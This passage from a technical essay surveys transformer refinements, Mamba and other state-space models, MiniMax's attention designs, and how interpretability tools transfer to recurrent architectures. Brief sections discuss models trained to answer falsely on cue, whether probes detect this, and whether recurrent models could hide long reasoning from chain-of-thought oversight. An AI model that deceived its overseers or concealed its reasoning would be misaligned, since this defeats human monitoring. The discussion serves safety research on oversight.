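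OpenAI's first GPT and Google's BERT, both from 2018, were transformers that learned from large amounts of general text, and nearly all leading language models since then have done the same. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found one reason why recurrent networks did worse at language modeling. They trained LSTMs and transformers on the same web text, with contexts of 1,024 tokens, and compared models of equal size. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the context equally well but fell behind on later ones. This weakness would be hard to see when translating single sentences, because most are short.

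Google Translate moved more slowly. *Recent Advances in Google Translate* (Caswell and Liang, 2020) announced in June 2020 that Google had replaced its 2016 system with one in which only the half that reads the source sentence was a transformer. The half that writes the translation was still a recurrent network, because Google's researchers had found that a transformer was much slower at this and not significantly better. The first large commercial replacement was therefore a hybrid, and developers build hybrids now for the same reason, to reduce the computing resources needed to produce each new token.

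The transformer came almost three years after the first attention paper, and the first leading language models followed about a year later. A successor could presumably spread as quickly once it had a clear lead, although a convincing test now requires vastly more computing than one machine can do in a few days.

### What has changed inside the transformer

Judging by the inputs each tool uses, the main changes since 2017 have required retraining and modest re-derivation, but every tool still has something to act on. One of the changes even helped. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured several of the gains on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters by swapping one component at a time and comparing how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

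The helpful change was to normalisation, which rescales vectors to keep their size under control. The 2017 design added a layer's output to the residual stream and then normalised the total. Developers soon moved normalisation to the layer's input, mainly because this made training more stable, and Gundlach and colleagues found that the move improved efficiency by 87%. Many models also use a simpler formula called RMSNorm, which added another 9%. The residual stream is now a plain running sum, whereas in the original design every layer rescaled everything that earlier layers had written. The logit lens and attribution graphs rely on the stream being a plain sum.

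Position encoding changed as well. The original transformer added a pattern of sine waves to each embedding. Rotary encoding instead rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so the attention score depends directly on the distance between two tokens. Estimates of the gain range from 10% to 70%, with 44% in the small-model tests. Rotary encoding also made models easier to extend to longer texts after training on mostly short ones. Researchers can read printed attention tables as before, but to study a head from its weights alone, they have to include the rotation, which gives a different query–key matrix for each distance.

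Gated feed-forward layers, usually the variant called SwiGLU, multiply two transformed copies of the input together instead of setting negative numbers to zero, as the 2017 layer did. They improve efficiency by about 17%. Transcoders only need to be retrained to work on these layers, since they learn from a layer's input and output. Studying single neurons is slightly harder, because each neuron's value is now a product of two quantities.

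Grouped and latent attention shrink the KV cache. A layer with 64 heads, each with keys and values of 128 numbers, stores 16,384 numbers per token. If groups of eight heads share their keys and values, that falls to 2,048. Latent attention, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, stores one compressed vector per token and reconstructs every head's keys and values from it. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, the memory demands of the original design would leave chips almost idle beyond a fairly short context. An extreme form of sharing from 2019 solved this but reduced quality somewhat, and the grouped and latent versions recovered most of the lost quality. Each head still has its own table of attention weights, but changing a cached key or value now affects several heads at once, so activation patching is less precise there.

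Mixture-of-experts layers let a model have many more parameters without using them all on every token. Gundlach and colleagues put the training gain at no more than twofold, based on other groups' results. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites later estimates of 7-fold and 20-fold, with gains that grow as models get larger. If those estimates are right, mixture-of-experts is the largest improvement to the transformer so far. A transcoder for one of these layers is harder to fit because it has to reproduce the behavior of a whole set of networks and the router that chooses between them. An attribution graph can treat the router's choice as fixed, as it does the attention weights.

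Sliding windows reduce the computation needed to process long texts, and Vaswani and colleagues had already suggested limiting attention to nearby tokens for that purpose. With a window of 1,024 tokens, a layer makes about 2% of the comparisons that full attention would make on a text of 100,000 tokens. The attention table has zeros outside the window. Information from further back has to travel through several layers, so its route is longer to trace.

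The gains from these changes also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with the older normalisation, position encoding, feed-forward layers and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured figure was 1.33. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined public model recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025 and scored the trained models on simple question-answering tests. Better recipes, which included optimisers and initialisation as well as architecture, raised efficiency 3.7-fold, while better data raised it 12-fold.

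Both experiments used small models, and Patel and Han warn against concluding that the architecture work hardly mattered. They think its main benefit was to make very large training runs possible. That seems right, since several of the changes above reduced instability or memory use, and those benefits would barely show up in a small test.

### Why the design has lasted

The transformer has lasted nine years partly because it fits existing hardware well. Vaswani and colleagues chose dot products over Bahdanau's scoring network because dot products could use highly optimised matrix multiplication code, although both methods needed about the same amount of computation in theory. The 2018 translation experiment shows how much this fit with hardware matters. The improved LSTM of Chen and colleagues needed 10% fewer operations per example than the big transformer, yet each GPU processed only 30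 examples per second with the LSTM, compared with 50 with the transformer. This means the same chip did roughly half as much useful arithmetic per second when running the LSTM. The team compensated by using 32 GPUs for the LSTM and 16 for the transformer.

Years of software work have added to this advantage. FlashAttention, a faster way to run the same attention calculation, sped up some training setups threefold, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Its author, who says they have no experience training language models, guesses that all such optimisation together could make a careless first implementation about 20 times faster. If that is even roughly right, a new architecture that needed a fifth of the operations could still train more slowly than a transformer until its own software was optimised.

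Predictable scaling also matters. Kaplan and colleagues found that a transformer's loss falls along a smooth curve as compute grows, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. With well-chosen settings, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. A laboratory can therefore use small training runs to forecast the results of a large one. A new architecture needs its own curves, which take time to get right. Kaplan's advice on how to divide compute between model size and data was wrong, and the field corrected it only in 2022, with the Chinchilla rule that the two should grow together.

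A very large training run may also fail. Patel and Han list common problems as runs grow, including exploding gradients, exhausted memory and impractically slow training. They saw gradient spikes with their GPT-3 recipe even at their small scale. A design that trains smoothly at a billion parameters may become unstable only in a run that a company cannot afford to lose, so cautious managers have good reason to stay with what worked last time.

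This caution may be weakening. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) observed that large laboratories had begun to accept bigger architectural changes, such as DeepSeek's latent attention, after focusing largely on scaling up from 2022 to 2024.

### Luck or merit?

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) used the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives, and argued that specialised chips make it increasingly expensive to explore other ideas. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies this argument to language models, suggesting that chips designed for transformers could lock the industry into that architecture, while text diffusion, which might be better in the long run, lacks efficient hardware.

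The main objection is that transformers won on merit, and there is good evidence for it. Kaplan's comparison matched models by size, so chip speed cannot explain why the LSTMs did worse on later tokens. Gundlach's experiments measured computation in operations rather than hours, and the LSTM still lost by a widening margin.

However, the 2018 translator shows that an LSTM with attention could match a transformer on quality, though it was much slower. Newer recurrent networks have done better. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) compares transformers with xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM whose compute grows only in proportion to the length of the text, using models from 80 million to 7 billion parameters. The xLSTM models consistently reached a lower loss for the same training compute.

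The old LSTM probably was worse than the transformer, then, but that is only weak evidence against recurrence in general. The LSTM handled long contexts poorly and was badly suited to parallel chips, and later designs have tried to fix both problems. Hardware can change too. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can influence chip design, for instance by writing algorithms for hardware that is not yet widely available, which creates a market for it. But that takes years, so an architecture that already runs well on today's chips has a much better chance of being used in leading models soon.

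### How much a new architecture could gain

The best evidence on the size of the gains comes from Gundlach and colleagues. Ho and colleagues had estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made language-model training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach's team tried to find which algorithms were responsible. They measure an improvement with a function f(C), defined so that if the old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance, the new method needs only C/f(C). Earlier work mostly treated f as a constant, but it can also grow with C, so that an improvement helps more at larger scales.

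To test for this, they trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size, up to 29 million parameters, on the same web text. Subtracting 1.9 from the loss, as the part that no model could remove, they fitted a curve to the best results at each level of compute:

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Modern transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The most important difference is in the exponents. The transformer's loss falls faster with compute, so its advantage roughly doubles each time the LSTM's compute grows tenfold. The advantage was about 8-fold at the smaller of the two scales they compared and 29-fold at the larger, and they estimate 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. The retro transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern transformer's, so the changes since 2017 gave a roughly constant benefit, whereas the benefit of switching from LSTMs grew with compute.

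Extending the curves to a typical large budget of 2023 gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold. Replacing the LSTM with the transformer contributes a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction 3.7, and everything else about 2.6, most of it from mixture-of-experts. Because these factors multiply, they are best compared by their logarithms, which attribute 72% of the progress to the change of architecture.

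These totals are very uncertain. The largest transformer used about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, and the 2023 budget was 1.3 × 10²², so the estimate extends the curves by nearly five orders of magnitude. Even with the curves fixed to the measured results at 10¹⁶ operations, changing the gap between the exponents by a quarter in either direction moves the total to between 485 and 35,860. The LSTM also had a single layer and no attention, which makes it a weaker baseline than the translation systems of 2016. On the other hand, the training texts were only 128 tokens long, and Kaplan's results suggest that longer ones would have hurt the LSTM more. The paper reporting these experiments also acknowledges that better tuning might narrow the gap. The finding that the switch to transformers mattered more than all the refinements looks much safer than any particular multiple.

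The scaling exponent matters most in judging a possible successor to the transformer. A design that is twice as efficient at every scale might offer less than good software engineering, and a laboratory could reasonably ignore it. If a design instead improved the exponent as much as the transformer did, it would eventually be hundreds of times more efficient, and no large developer could ignore it. The study does not show that such a design exists. Gundlach and colleagues stress that progress measured against LSTMs can continue indefinitely even when there is no progress against current models.

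A better scaling exponent could also be hard to spot early, because at small scales the new design might look only slightly better, or even worse. The companies with the most compute are therefore most likely to recognise it. Forethought is more optimistic, arguing that such an improvement becomes harder to miss as compute budgets grow, and that even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM today.

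All of these figures measure the cost of training. Grouped attention barely reduces that cost, but developers adopted it widely because it makes models cheaper to run. They could adopt a new architecture in leading models for the same reason if it made long texts cheap enough to process, even if it learned no better than a transformer.

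## Mamba and other state-space models

State-space models are the best-known attempt to process long texts more efficiently. They replace the transformer's KV cache, which grows with the text, with a memory of fixed size. This saves a great deal of computation but makes the models worse at retrieving information from earlier in the text. Developers have so far built purely recurrent language models only at small sizes. Interpretability researchers have tried many of their transformer tools on state-space models, and most work after some adaptation.

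### What a long text costs

Take a transformer with 60 layers and 8 key-value heads of width 128 in each layer, which stores every number in 2 bytes. Each token adds a key and a value to every head's cache:

60 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes = 245,760 bytes

That is about 246 kB per token, or 246 GB for a text of a million tokens. A company needs a separate cache for each user it serves. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (Batista, Vatai and Wahib, 2026) notes that memory capacity is usually the binding constraint when a model generates text.

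Now suppose that each layer has 64 recurrent heads instead, and that each head keeps a table of 128 by 128 numbers:

60 layers × 64 heads × 128 × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 125,829,120 bytes

The fixed state takes up about 126 MB, however long the text is. The cache becomes larger than this after 512 tokens, and at a million tokens it is nearly 2,000 times as large.

The difference also affects speed, because the model has to read its whole memory to produce each new token. A chip that reads 3 terabytes per second would take 82 milliseconds per token to read the full cache and 0.04 milliseconds to read the fixed state. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the speed of a small Llama transformer with that of its own recurrent model. At 512 tokens, the two took about equally long to process a prompt and generate text, but at 16,384 tokens the transformer took seven times as long.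 The transformer still processed the prompt faster, so the recurrent model saved time only when generating text.

### How a state-space layer works

A state-space layer handles each channel (one entry of the vector it receives for a token) with a small recurrence. In the form that Mamba uses, it is

hₜ = exp(ΔₜA)hₜ₋₁ + ΔₜBₜxₜ,  yₜ = Cₜᵀhₜ

Here xₜ is the channel's input at token t, hₜ is the state (a short list of numbers), and yₜ is the output. Bₜ determines how the input enters the state, and Cₜ determines how the layer computes the output from the state. The entries of A are negative, so exp(ΔₜA), which sets how much of the old state the layer keeps, lies between 0 and 1.

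In earlier state-space models such as S4, the values of Δ, B and C were the same for every token. The layer's output was therefore a fixed weighted sum of past inputs, which made the layer very efficient. But a layer with fixed weights can't give "France" more weight than "of", and according to *Mamba* (2023), by Albert Gu and Tri Dao, such models were less effective on text.

Mamba is called "selective" because it computes Δₜ, Bₜ and Cₜ from the current token. If an entry of A is −1, a token with Δₜ = 0.01 leaves 99% of the old state in place and writes almost nothing. With Δₜ = 3, only 5% of the old state remains and the new token largely replaces it. An LSTM's gates do a similar job, but they depend on the network's previous output, while Mamba's depend only on the output of the layer below for the current token.

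Because of this, training can run in parallel. The software first computes the decay and the new content for every token at once, which turns each update into hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜ with known aₜ and bₜ. Two updates in a row then give

h₂ = a₂a₁h₀ + (a₂b₁ + b₂)

This has the same form as a single update, so the chip can merge the updates for neighbouring tokens into pairs, pairs into fours, and so on. A text of 1,024 tokens takes about ten rounds of merging instead of 1,024 steps. The chip cannot merge an LSTM's updates this way because they are nonlinear.

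A Mamba model is a stack of identical blocks that each add their output to a residual stream. Each block applies a short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it, then the state-space recurrence, then a gate that scales the result. The model has no separate feed-forward layers, because each block does the work of both the attention and feed-forward layers in a transformer.

### Mamba-2 and Mamba-3

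In Mamba-2, Dao and Gu made training faster by simplifying A to a single number per head, so all entries of a head's state decay at the same rate. The layer can then use the attention-like form described in the first section. The software cuts the text into chunks, computes a table of token-to-token weights inside each chunk, and passes only the state from one chunk to the next. Most of the computation becomes matrix multiplication, which GPUs do very quickly, and the total computation still grows only in proportion to the text's length. Lahoti and colleagues, whose team includes Gu and Dao, think this simplification reduced the model's quality somewhat.

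Mamba-3 is designed mainly for generating text. While generating, an ordinary state-space layer does about 2.5 operations for every byte it moves, whereas Nvidia's H100 chip could do around 295, so most of the chip's computing capacity goes unused. One variant of Mamba-3 writes several inputs into the state at once. It does up to four times as much arithmetic in about the same time, and the model performs better.

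Mamba-3's update rule also now includes the previous token's input as well as the current one, which let the team drop the short convolution, and it can rotate the state as well as shrink it. The model alternates its recurrent layers with ordinary feed-forward layers, as a Llama transformer does, so the newest Mamba is closer to a transformer in its overall layout than the first one was.

At 1.5 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, Mamba-3 averaged 56.4% on a set of standard language tests and its multi-input variant averaged 57.6%, compared with 55.7% for Mamba-2 and 55.4% for a transformer trained in the same way. Recurrence no longer seems to lower performance on short texts at this scale.

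### What a fixed memory loses

Copying a text word for word is the clearest test of a fixed-size memory. A state of b bits can distinguish at most 2ᵇ different texts, so any recurrent model with a fixed-size state must fail once the text is long enough. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved this limit in *Repeat After Me* and showed that a two-layer transformer can copy strings of exponential length. They also found that pretrained transformers were much better than pretrained state-space models at copying and retrieving information from their context.

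The theoretical limit is much higher, though. The 126 MB state from the example above holds about a billion bits. At 17 bits per token, which is enough to identify any token in a vocabulary of 128,000, the state could in principle store about 59 million tokens exactly. Real models fail on much shorter texts, so raw capacity can't be the only problem.

Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, looked for this other cause in two Mamba-2 models of about 8 billion parameters. They gave each model a name and then a phone book, and asked for that person's number. Because the name came first, the model needed to store only that person's ten-digit number. Accuracy still fell as the phone book got longer. Putting the word "target" in front of the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phone books.

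The cause was timing. Without the extra word, a linear probe could not easily detect from a token's vector that its entry was the relevant one until nearly ten layers in, and the gates did not reflect this until several layers later. By then, some of the layers that should have written the number into the state had already failed to do so. The researchers confirmed this by raising Δ for the ten digits of the right number, which brought accuracy close to 100%.

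This makes part of the weakness look fixable, since better training or a different arrangement of layers might get the information to the gates sooner. Either change would help less when the question comes after the text, because the model then has to process the text without information about which parts it will need.

The retrieval results for Mamba-3 fit this picture. Lahoti and colleagues tested their 1.5-billion-parameter models on texts of up to 2,048 tokens:

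| Model | Extraction from documents (SWDE) | Extraction from documents (FDA) | Trivia questions (TQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 48.9 | 58.4 | 67.5 |
| Mamba-2 | 30.7 | 23.7 | 64.3 |
| Mamba-3 | 28.5 | 23.4 | 64.5 |
| Hybrid, five Mamba-3 layers per attention layer | 58.5 | 65.9 | 64.8 |

Mamba-3 nearly matched the transformer on trivia but got less than half its score on FDA, even though FDA's texts are only a few pages long. Adding a few attention layers more than made up the difference. The recurrent models' one advantage in retrieval was on texts twice as long as those in training. The transformer never found a sentence hidden in these texts, while Mamba-3 found it 88% of the time in the easiest version of the test. Lahoti and colleagues suggest that the transformer's position encoding may explain its failure.

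### State tracking and hidden reasoning

Fixed-state models also have trouble tracking something that changes. Suppose someone shuffles five cups by swapping two at a time, and the model must say where each one ended up. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024), by Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, proves that S4 and Mamba are limited to computations that a highly parallel circuit of fixed depth could do, so they cannot solve this problem for texts of arbitrary length. A traditional recurrent network with one layer learns it easily. Transformers share Mamba's limitation, so this is not a reason to prefer them, but Mamba lacks an ability people often expect from a recurrent network.

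Parity, which is whether a string contains an odd number of ones, is much easier to track. The model needs to flip its state at every 1, but Mamba-2 can only multiply the state by a number between 0 and 1, which never changes its sign. Mamba-3 can flip the state by rotating it 180 degrees. In tests by Lahoti and colleagues, Mamba-3 solved parity perfectly, while Mamba-2 did no better than guessing. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal also showed that a state-space model can learn the five-item problem if its transitions depend on the input in a richer way, so the limit applies to current designs and not to all state-space models.

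The limit is good for oversight because it should keep Mamba from carrying on a long train of thought in its state without writing anything down. The state of layer 20 cannot affect how layer 20 processes later tokens, because the gates take their input from the layer below. The whole chain of updates therefore reduces to a sum that a computer can evaluate in a few rounds. As in a transformer, a result from a late layer has to pass through written text to get back to an early one, so Mamba should have roughly the same opaque serial depth as a transformer with as many layers.

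Unlike Mamba, nonlinear recurrent networks could add another step of sequential computation with each token. Slow training has kept them out of large models until now. *ParaRNN* (2025) describes a way to train versions of the LSTM and the related GRU in parallel, at up to 7 billion parameters. Mamba-2 still predicted text best, but the nonlinear networks were competitive and often beat a transformer on downstream tests. If such networks succeed at scale, they would weaken the case for relying on the chain of thought far more than a switch to Mamba would.

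### How large purely recurrent models have become

The best comparison at a moderately large scale is Nvidia's *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024), which covers a transformer, a pure Mamba-2 model and a hybrid, each with 8 billion parameters and trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. The hybrid did best overall on 12 common language tasks, beating the transformer by 2.65 points on average. The pure model was well behind the transformer at looking up phone numbers, even when it was given the name before the list of numbers. Yarden and colleagues set out to explain this result.

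Developers have not gone much further with pure recurrence. In a November 2026 comparison of methods by Batista and colleagues, the largest model pretrained without any attention is a 14-billion-parameter version of RWKV, a 2023 architecture that uses a form of linear attention as its recurrence. That model is far from the frontier in both size and age. The largest hybrid in the same comparison has 2.8 trillion parameters, 200 times as many.

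Researchers have also converted trained transformers to use linear attention. LoLCATs did this to the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with only a short round of further training. This is a much larger model, but it acquired nearly all its abilities as a transformer. The developers of LoLCATs tested it on long texts only with an 8-billion-parameter model. Batista and colleagues report that this model could not retrieve a passkey hidden in 8,000 tokens unless the conversion had included training on that task.

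Lahoti and colleagues predict that recurrent layers will mostly appear in hybrids, because some full attention makes up for their poor retrieval. That seems likely, since a few attention layers were enough in their own tests. Hybrids lose part of the memory savings, though. If ten of the 60 layers in the earlier example kept full attention, the cache for a million tokens would still take 41 GB.

### Tools that read the residual stream

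Mamba and RWKV both have a residual stream, so interpretability tools that need only a vector from a fixed place should work after retraining. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested this in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* The results support the architecture-independent part of the white-box argument that Nora Belrose had published a year earlier.

The team tested steering with multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, such as sycophancy and wanting to avoid being shut down. They computed a steering vector for each behaviour and compared Mamba at 2.8 billion parameters with BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same data. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.20 in BTLM. It had almost no effect on either model for some behaviours, including sycophancy. RWKV at 7 billion parameters also responded more weakly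 than a Llama 2 model, though more consistently.

Recurrent models can be steered through their state as well as their residual stream. Researchers computed a steering vector for the state and added it once, just before the model began its answer, whereas the usual method adds a vector at every token. With a vector for "use French" instead of "write in English", RWKV responded in French to a request for a story about dogs. Steering the state and the residual stream together worked slightly better than steering either alone, but the combined gain was smaller than the sum of the separate gains, perhaps because changing the stream already alters the state.

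The logit lens also worked, but in early layers it returned the input word, because Mamba uses the same matrix to encode input tokens and to score output tokens. A "tuned" lens, which learns a small correction for each layer, gave predictions that improved steadily with depth, as it does in transformers.

The probing experiment is the most relevant to safety. The team fine-tuned copies of Mamba and BTLM, a transformer, on eleven tasks so that they answered correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and wrongly when it contained "Bob". They trained probes on easy questions with Alice, then tested whether the probes could recover the true answer to hard questions with Bob, where the model's own answer was false. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true case above a random false one, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. A simple probe based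 on differences between averages scored 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on BTLM, and logistic regression scored 0.76 and 0.69.

The probes found the truth about as well in a recurrent model as in a transformer, although on two of the arithmetic tasks they did no better than chance in either. A detector for unusual internal activity did slightly worse on Mamba, where the version based on averages scored 0.82, compared with 0.85 on the transformer. However, these models were trained to give false answers on cue, which may be easier to detect than deception that a model learned by itself.

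### Do the two architectures learn the same features?

Retraining a sparse autoencoder is useful only if the new model has features worth finding. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on every layer of two very small models, the transformer Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. They ran both models on a million tokens and matched each Pythia feature with the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most closely.

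The average correlation was 0.74. For comparison, the team measured two upper limits. Two Pythia models trained from different random seeds had a correlation of 0.76, and two sets of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model had a correlation of 0.81. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the correlation only slightly more than retraining the same architecture did. Individual neurons hardly matched, which is a reason to expect more from feature-based tools than from neuron-based ones.

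The best matches were mostly simple features, such as one that responds to a single word or punctuation mark. Features for broader themes usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. A laboratory would care most about complicated features, like those for deception or for recognising a test, and the evidence that they match is weaker. Complicated features also match less well between two transformers, so part of this weakness is not specific to Mamba.

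Wang and colleagues also found that Mamba often writes information about a token into the state at the next token, because of its short convolution. In "The capital of France is", for example, information about "France" might enter the state at "is". A researcher who reuses a transformer method without checking for this difference could look at the wrong token.

### Locating and editing facts

Activation patching transfers well from transformers to Mamba, at least on the residual stream. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) compared Mamba with Pythia, a transformer, using models with 2.8 billion parameters each. They ran prompts such as "Michael Jordan professionally played", then replaced Jordan with Pelé and restored the original activations one at a time to see which brought back "basketball". Across 400 facts, the important activations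 were at the last token of the name in early and middle layers and at the last token of the prompt in late layers, as in transformers.

The components within Mamba's layers matched those of a transformer less closely. In a transformer, the feed-forward layers matter when the model processes the name but not at the end of the prompt, which suggests that they look up the fact. The team found no component of Mamba with that specialised role.

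The researchers could still edit facts in Mamba using ROME, a method designed for transformers. ROME makes a small change to one weight matrix so that the model responds as if, for instance, Emmanuel Macron were the president of England. It normally edits a feed-forward matrix, which Mamba does not have, so the researchers tried three other matrices in every layer. All three worked across a range of early and middle layers, and the block's output matrix gave the best results. The researchers also tested whether a simple linear formula could replace the model's own computation in getting from a name to a fact. The formula reproduced more than half of the facts for 10 of 26 types of relation in Mamba and for 11 in Pythia, a transformer.

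One method for tracing information through transformers transferred only partly to Mamba. In a transformer, researchers can cut the connection between two particular tokens by setting one attention weight to zero. Mamba's convolution and the nonlinear function after it mix neighbouring tokens before they reach the state, so Sharma and colleagues could not block one token's influence on just one other token. They could only block its influence on all later tokens, which shows much less precisely where information goes.

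### Attention tables for a model without attention

Mamba has no attention weights to print, but researchers can calculate something similar. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, wrote out the recurrence in full and collected the terms. The weight that token i gives to an earlier token j is

αᵢⱼ = Cᵢ(Aᵢ···Aⱼ₊₁)Bⱼ

where each A now stands for the whole decay factor exp(ΔA) at that token and B includes the factor Δ. As in the form that Dao and Gu derived, Cᵢ acts as the query, Bⱼ as the key and the product between them as the decay. The table is exact for the state-space part of the block, but it leaves out the convolution and the gate.

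The main difficulty is the number of tables, since a transformer layer has one per head and a Mamba layer has at least one per channel. Ali and colleagues estimate that Mamba yields about a thousand times as many as a transformer. They averaged the tables over all channels, and the resulting explanations scored about as well as those for transformers of similar size. Their method was designed mainly for image models, where it highlights the parts of a picture that affected the label. Averaging also hides what each channel does, so the method can't yet replace studying individual attention heads.

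Mohan, Gupta and colleagues later used these tables in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) to find places in Mamba where too much information passes through too few components. Multiplying the activity there by a constant improved scores by 8.27% on average across seven state-space models and six benchmarks. In the 130-million-parameter Mamba, however, the method amplified 668 of the 768 components in the chosen layer, so it is far from precise. The autoencoders in this study also compressed the activations instead of expanding them into a large dictionary, so the study provides little evidence about the kind that laboratories use.

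The phone-book study by Yarden and colleagues is a better sign of progress. It probed the stream, the gates and the state, patched the gates, and used the results to explain a real failure in an 8-billion-parameter model. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists basic open questions about Mamba and RWKV, including how to trace causes through a series of state updates and whether the state packs many features into the same numbers.

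### The size of each break

The table applies the three sizes of break to pure Mamba models. Verdicts that cite no study are expectations based on what the tool requires.

| Tool | Size of break | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | needs only retraining | Paulo and colleagues; Yarden and colleagues |
| Steering vector | needs only retraining, with somewhat weaker effects | Paulo and colleagues |
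| Sparse autoencoder | needs only retraining | Wang and colleagues, on very small models |
| Natural language autoencoder | needs only retraining | expected |
| Logit lens | needs only retraining of a correction for each layer | Paulo and colleagues |
| Activation patching | none for the residual stream; re-derived for gates and state | Sharma and colleagues; Yarden and colleagues |
| Fact editing | re-derived, by choosing a different matrix | Sharma and colleagues |
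| Transcoder | re-derived for the first Mamba; only retraining for Mamba-3 | expected |
| Attribution graph | re-derived | expected |
| Attention-head analysis | re-derived, with far more tables to read | Ali and colleagues |
| Cutting the link between two tokens | re-derived only in part | Sharma and colleagues |

The last few rows could look better for Mamba-3 than for the models studied so far. Mamba-3 has feed-forward layers again, so transcoders have something to replace. It also drops the convolution and the nonlinear function that came with it, which caused much of the trouble for Sharma and colleagues. Holding Mamba-3's gates and normalisation factors fixed at their values on one prompt makes each recurrent layer a linear function of its inputs. Attribution graphs already treat attention the same way, so the mathematics for a Mamba-3 version should be fairly simple, though interpreting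 the resulting graphs could be harder.

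## MiniMax: linear attention adopted, dropped, then replaced by sparse attention

The Chinese company MiniMax released a very large model with mostly linear attention in January 2025, went back to full attention in October, and had moved to sparse attention by June 2026. Its engineers explained the changes in unusual detail, including what went wrong. Under the narrow test from the first section, MiniMax stopped using transformers, returned to them and then stopped again, but under the broad test it used them throughout.

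| Model | Date | Full-attention layers | Other mixing layers | Narrow test | Broad test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-01, M1 | January and June 2025 | 10 of 80 | 70 linear | not | transformer |
| M2 | October 2025 | 62 of 62 | none | transformer | transformer |
| M3 | 2026 | 3 of 60 | 57 sparse | not | transformer |

### Linear attention in seven layers out of eight

MiniMax-01 had 456 billion parameters and used 45.9 billion of them for each token. One full-attention layer followed every seven linear ones, so only ten of its 80 layers needed a growing KV cache. *MiniMax-01* (2025) presents the model as the first successful use of linear attention at such a scale. MiniMax trained it on texts of up to a million tokens and reported that it could handle up to four million when in use.

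The linear layers used a method called lightning attention. Like Mamba-2, it cuts the text into blocks and carries only a running total S from one block to the next. For each block it computes

output = [(QKᵀ) ∘ M]V + QS,  then S ← S + KᵀV

The first term compares the tokens inside the block directly, with M masking later tokens, and the second brings in everything from earlier blocks.

In June 2025 MiniMax built a reasoning model, M1, on this base. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) estimates that M1 needed about 25% as much computation as DeepSeek's R1 to write 100,000 tokens. That saving matters most in reinforcement learning, where a model writes many long answers and developers reward the good ones. M1's whole reinforcement-learning run took three weeks on 512 GPUs, which cost about $535,000 to rent.

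During the run, M1's rewards did not grow until MiniMax fixed a mismatch in numerical precision between the software that generated the model's answers and the software that trained on them. MiniMax also found that gradients could suddenly explode if it lengthened the training texts too quickly.

### Why M2 returned to full attention

M2 had 229.9 billion parameters, 9.8 billion of them active per token, and full attention in every layer. Sun, who headed the model's pretraining, explained the choice in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* The main reason Sun gave was that the company couldn't reliably measure how much linear attention reduced quality. On the standard benchmarks of the time, the hybrid of linear and full attention had looked as good as full attention alone, but at larger scale it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which requires combining several pieces of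 information.

The team then devised tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. But Sun did not know whether those tests would still predict real performance in a bigger model, or what other weaknesses the tests missed. Harder tasks also need far more computation to show a statistically significant difference.

The other reasons concerned engineering:

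- **Numerical precision.** Services store a model's memory in low-precision numbers to save space, and linear attention is much more sensitive to this than full attention. One likely cause is that a linear layer keeps adding to the same table, so rounding errors can build up, whereas the software writes each KV cache entry only once.
- **Prefix caching.** Most requests begin with text that the service has already processed, such as the earlier turns of a conversation. With full attention, the software can reuse the old cache up to the exact token where the new text differs. A linear layer has blended all the tokens together, so the software needs a copy of the table saved at the right point.
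- **Speculative decoding.** A small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in one run. If the large model rejects the third token, the software deletes the cache entries from there on. With linear attention it has to restore an earlier copy of the table instead.

Many linear designs also leave GPUs partly idle, even in training, because moving data takes longer than the arithmetic. According to MiniMax (2025), linear attention should in theory need less compute than full attention beyond only a few thousand tokens, but achieving this in practice would have required solving these problems first. Sun thought all three listed problems looked solvable.

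So the engineering obstacles were a reason to wait. The loss in multi-hop reasoning is potentially more serious, because better software would not remove it. It is also harder for outsiders to assess, since Sun gave no scores for it and the detailed numbers MiniMax later published came from an experiment with a different design.

### The sliding-window experiment

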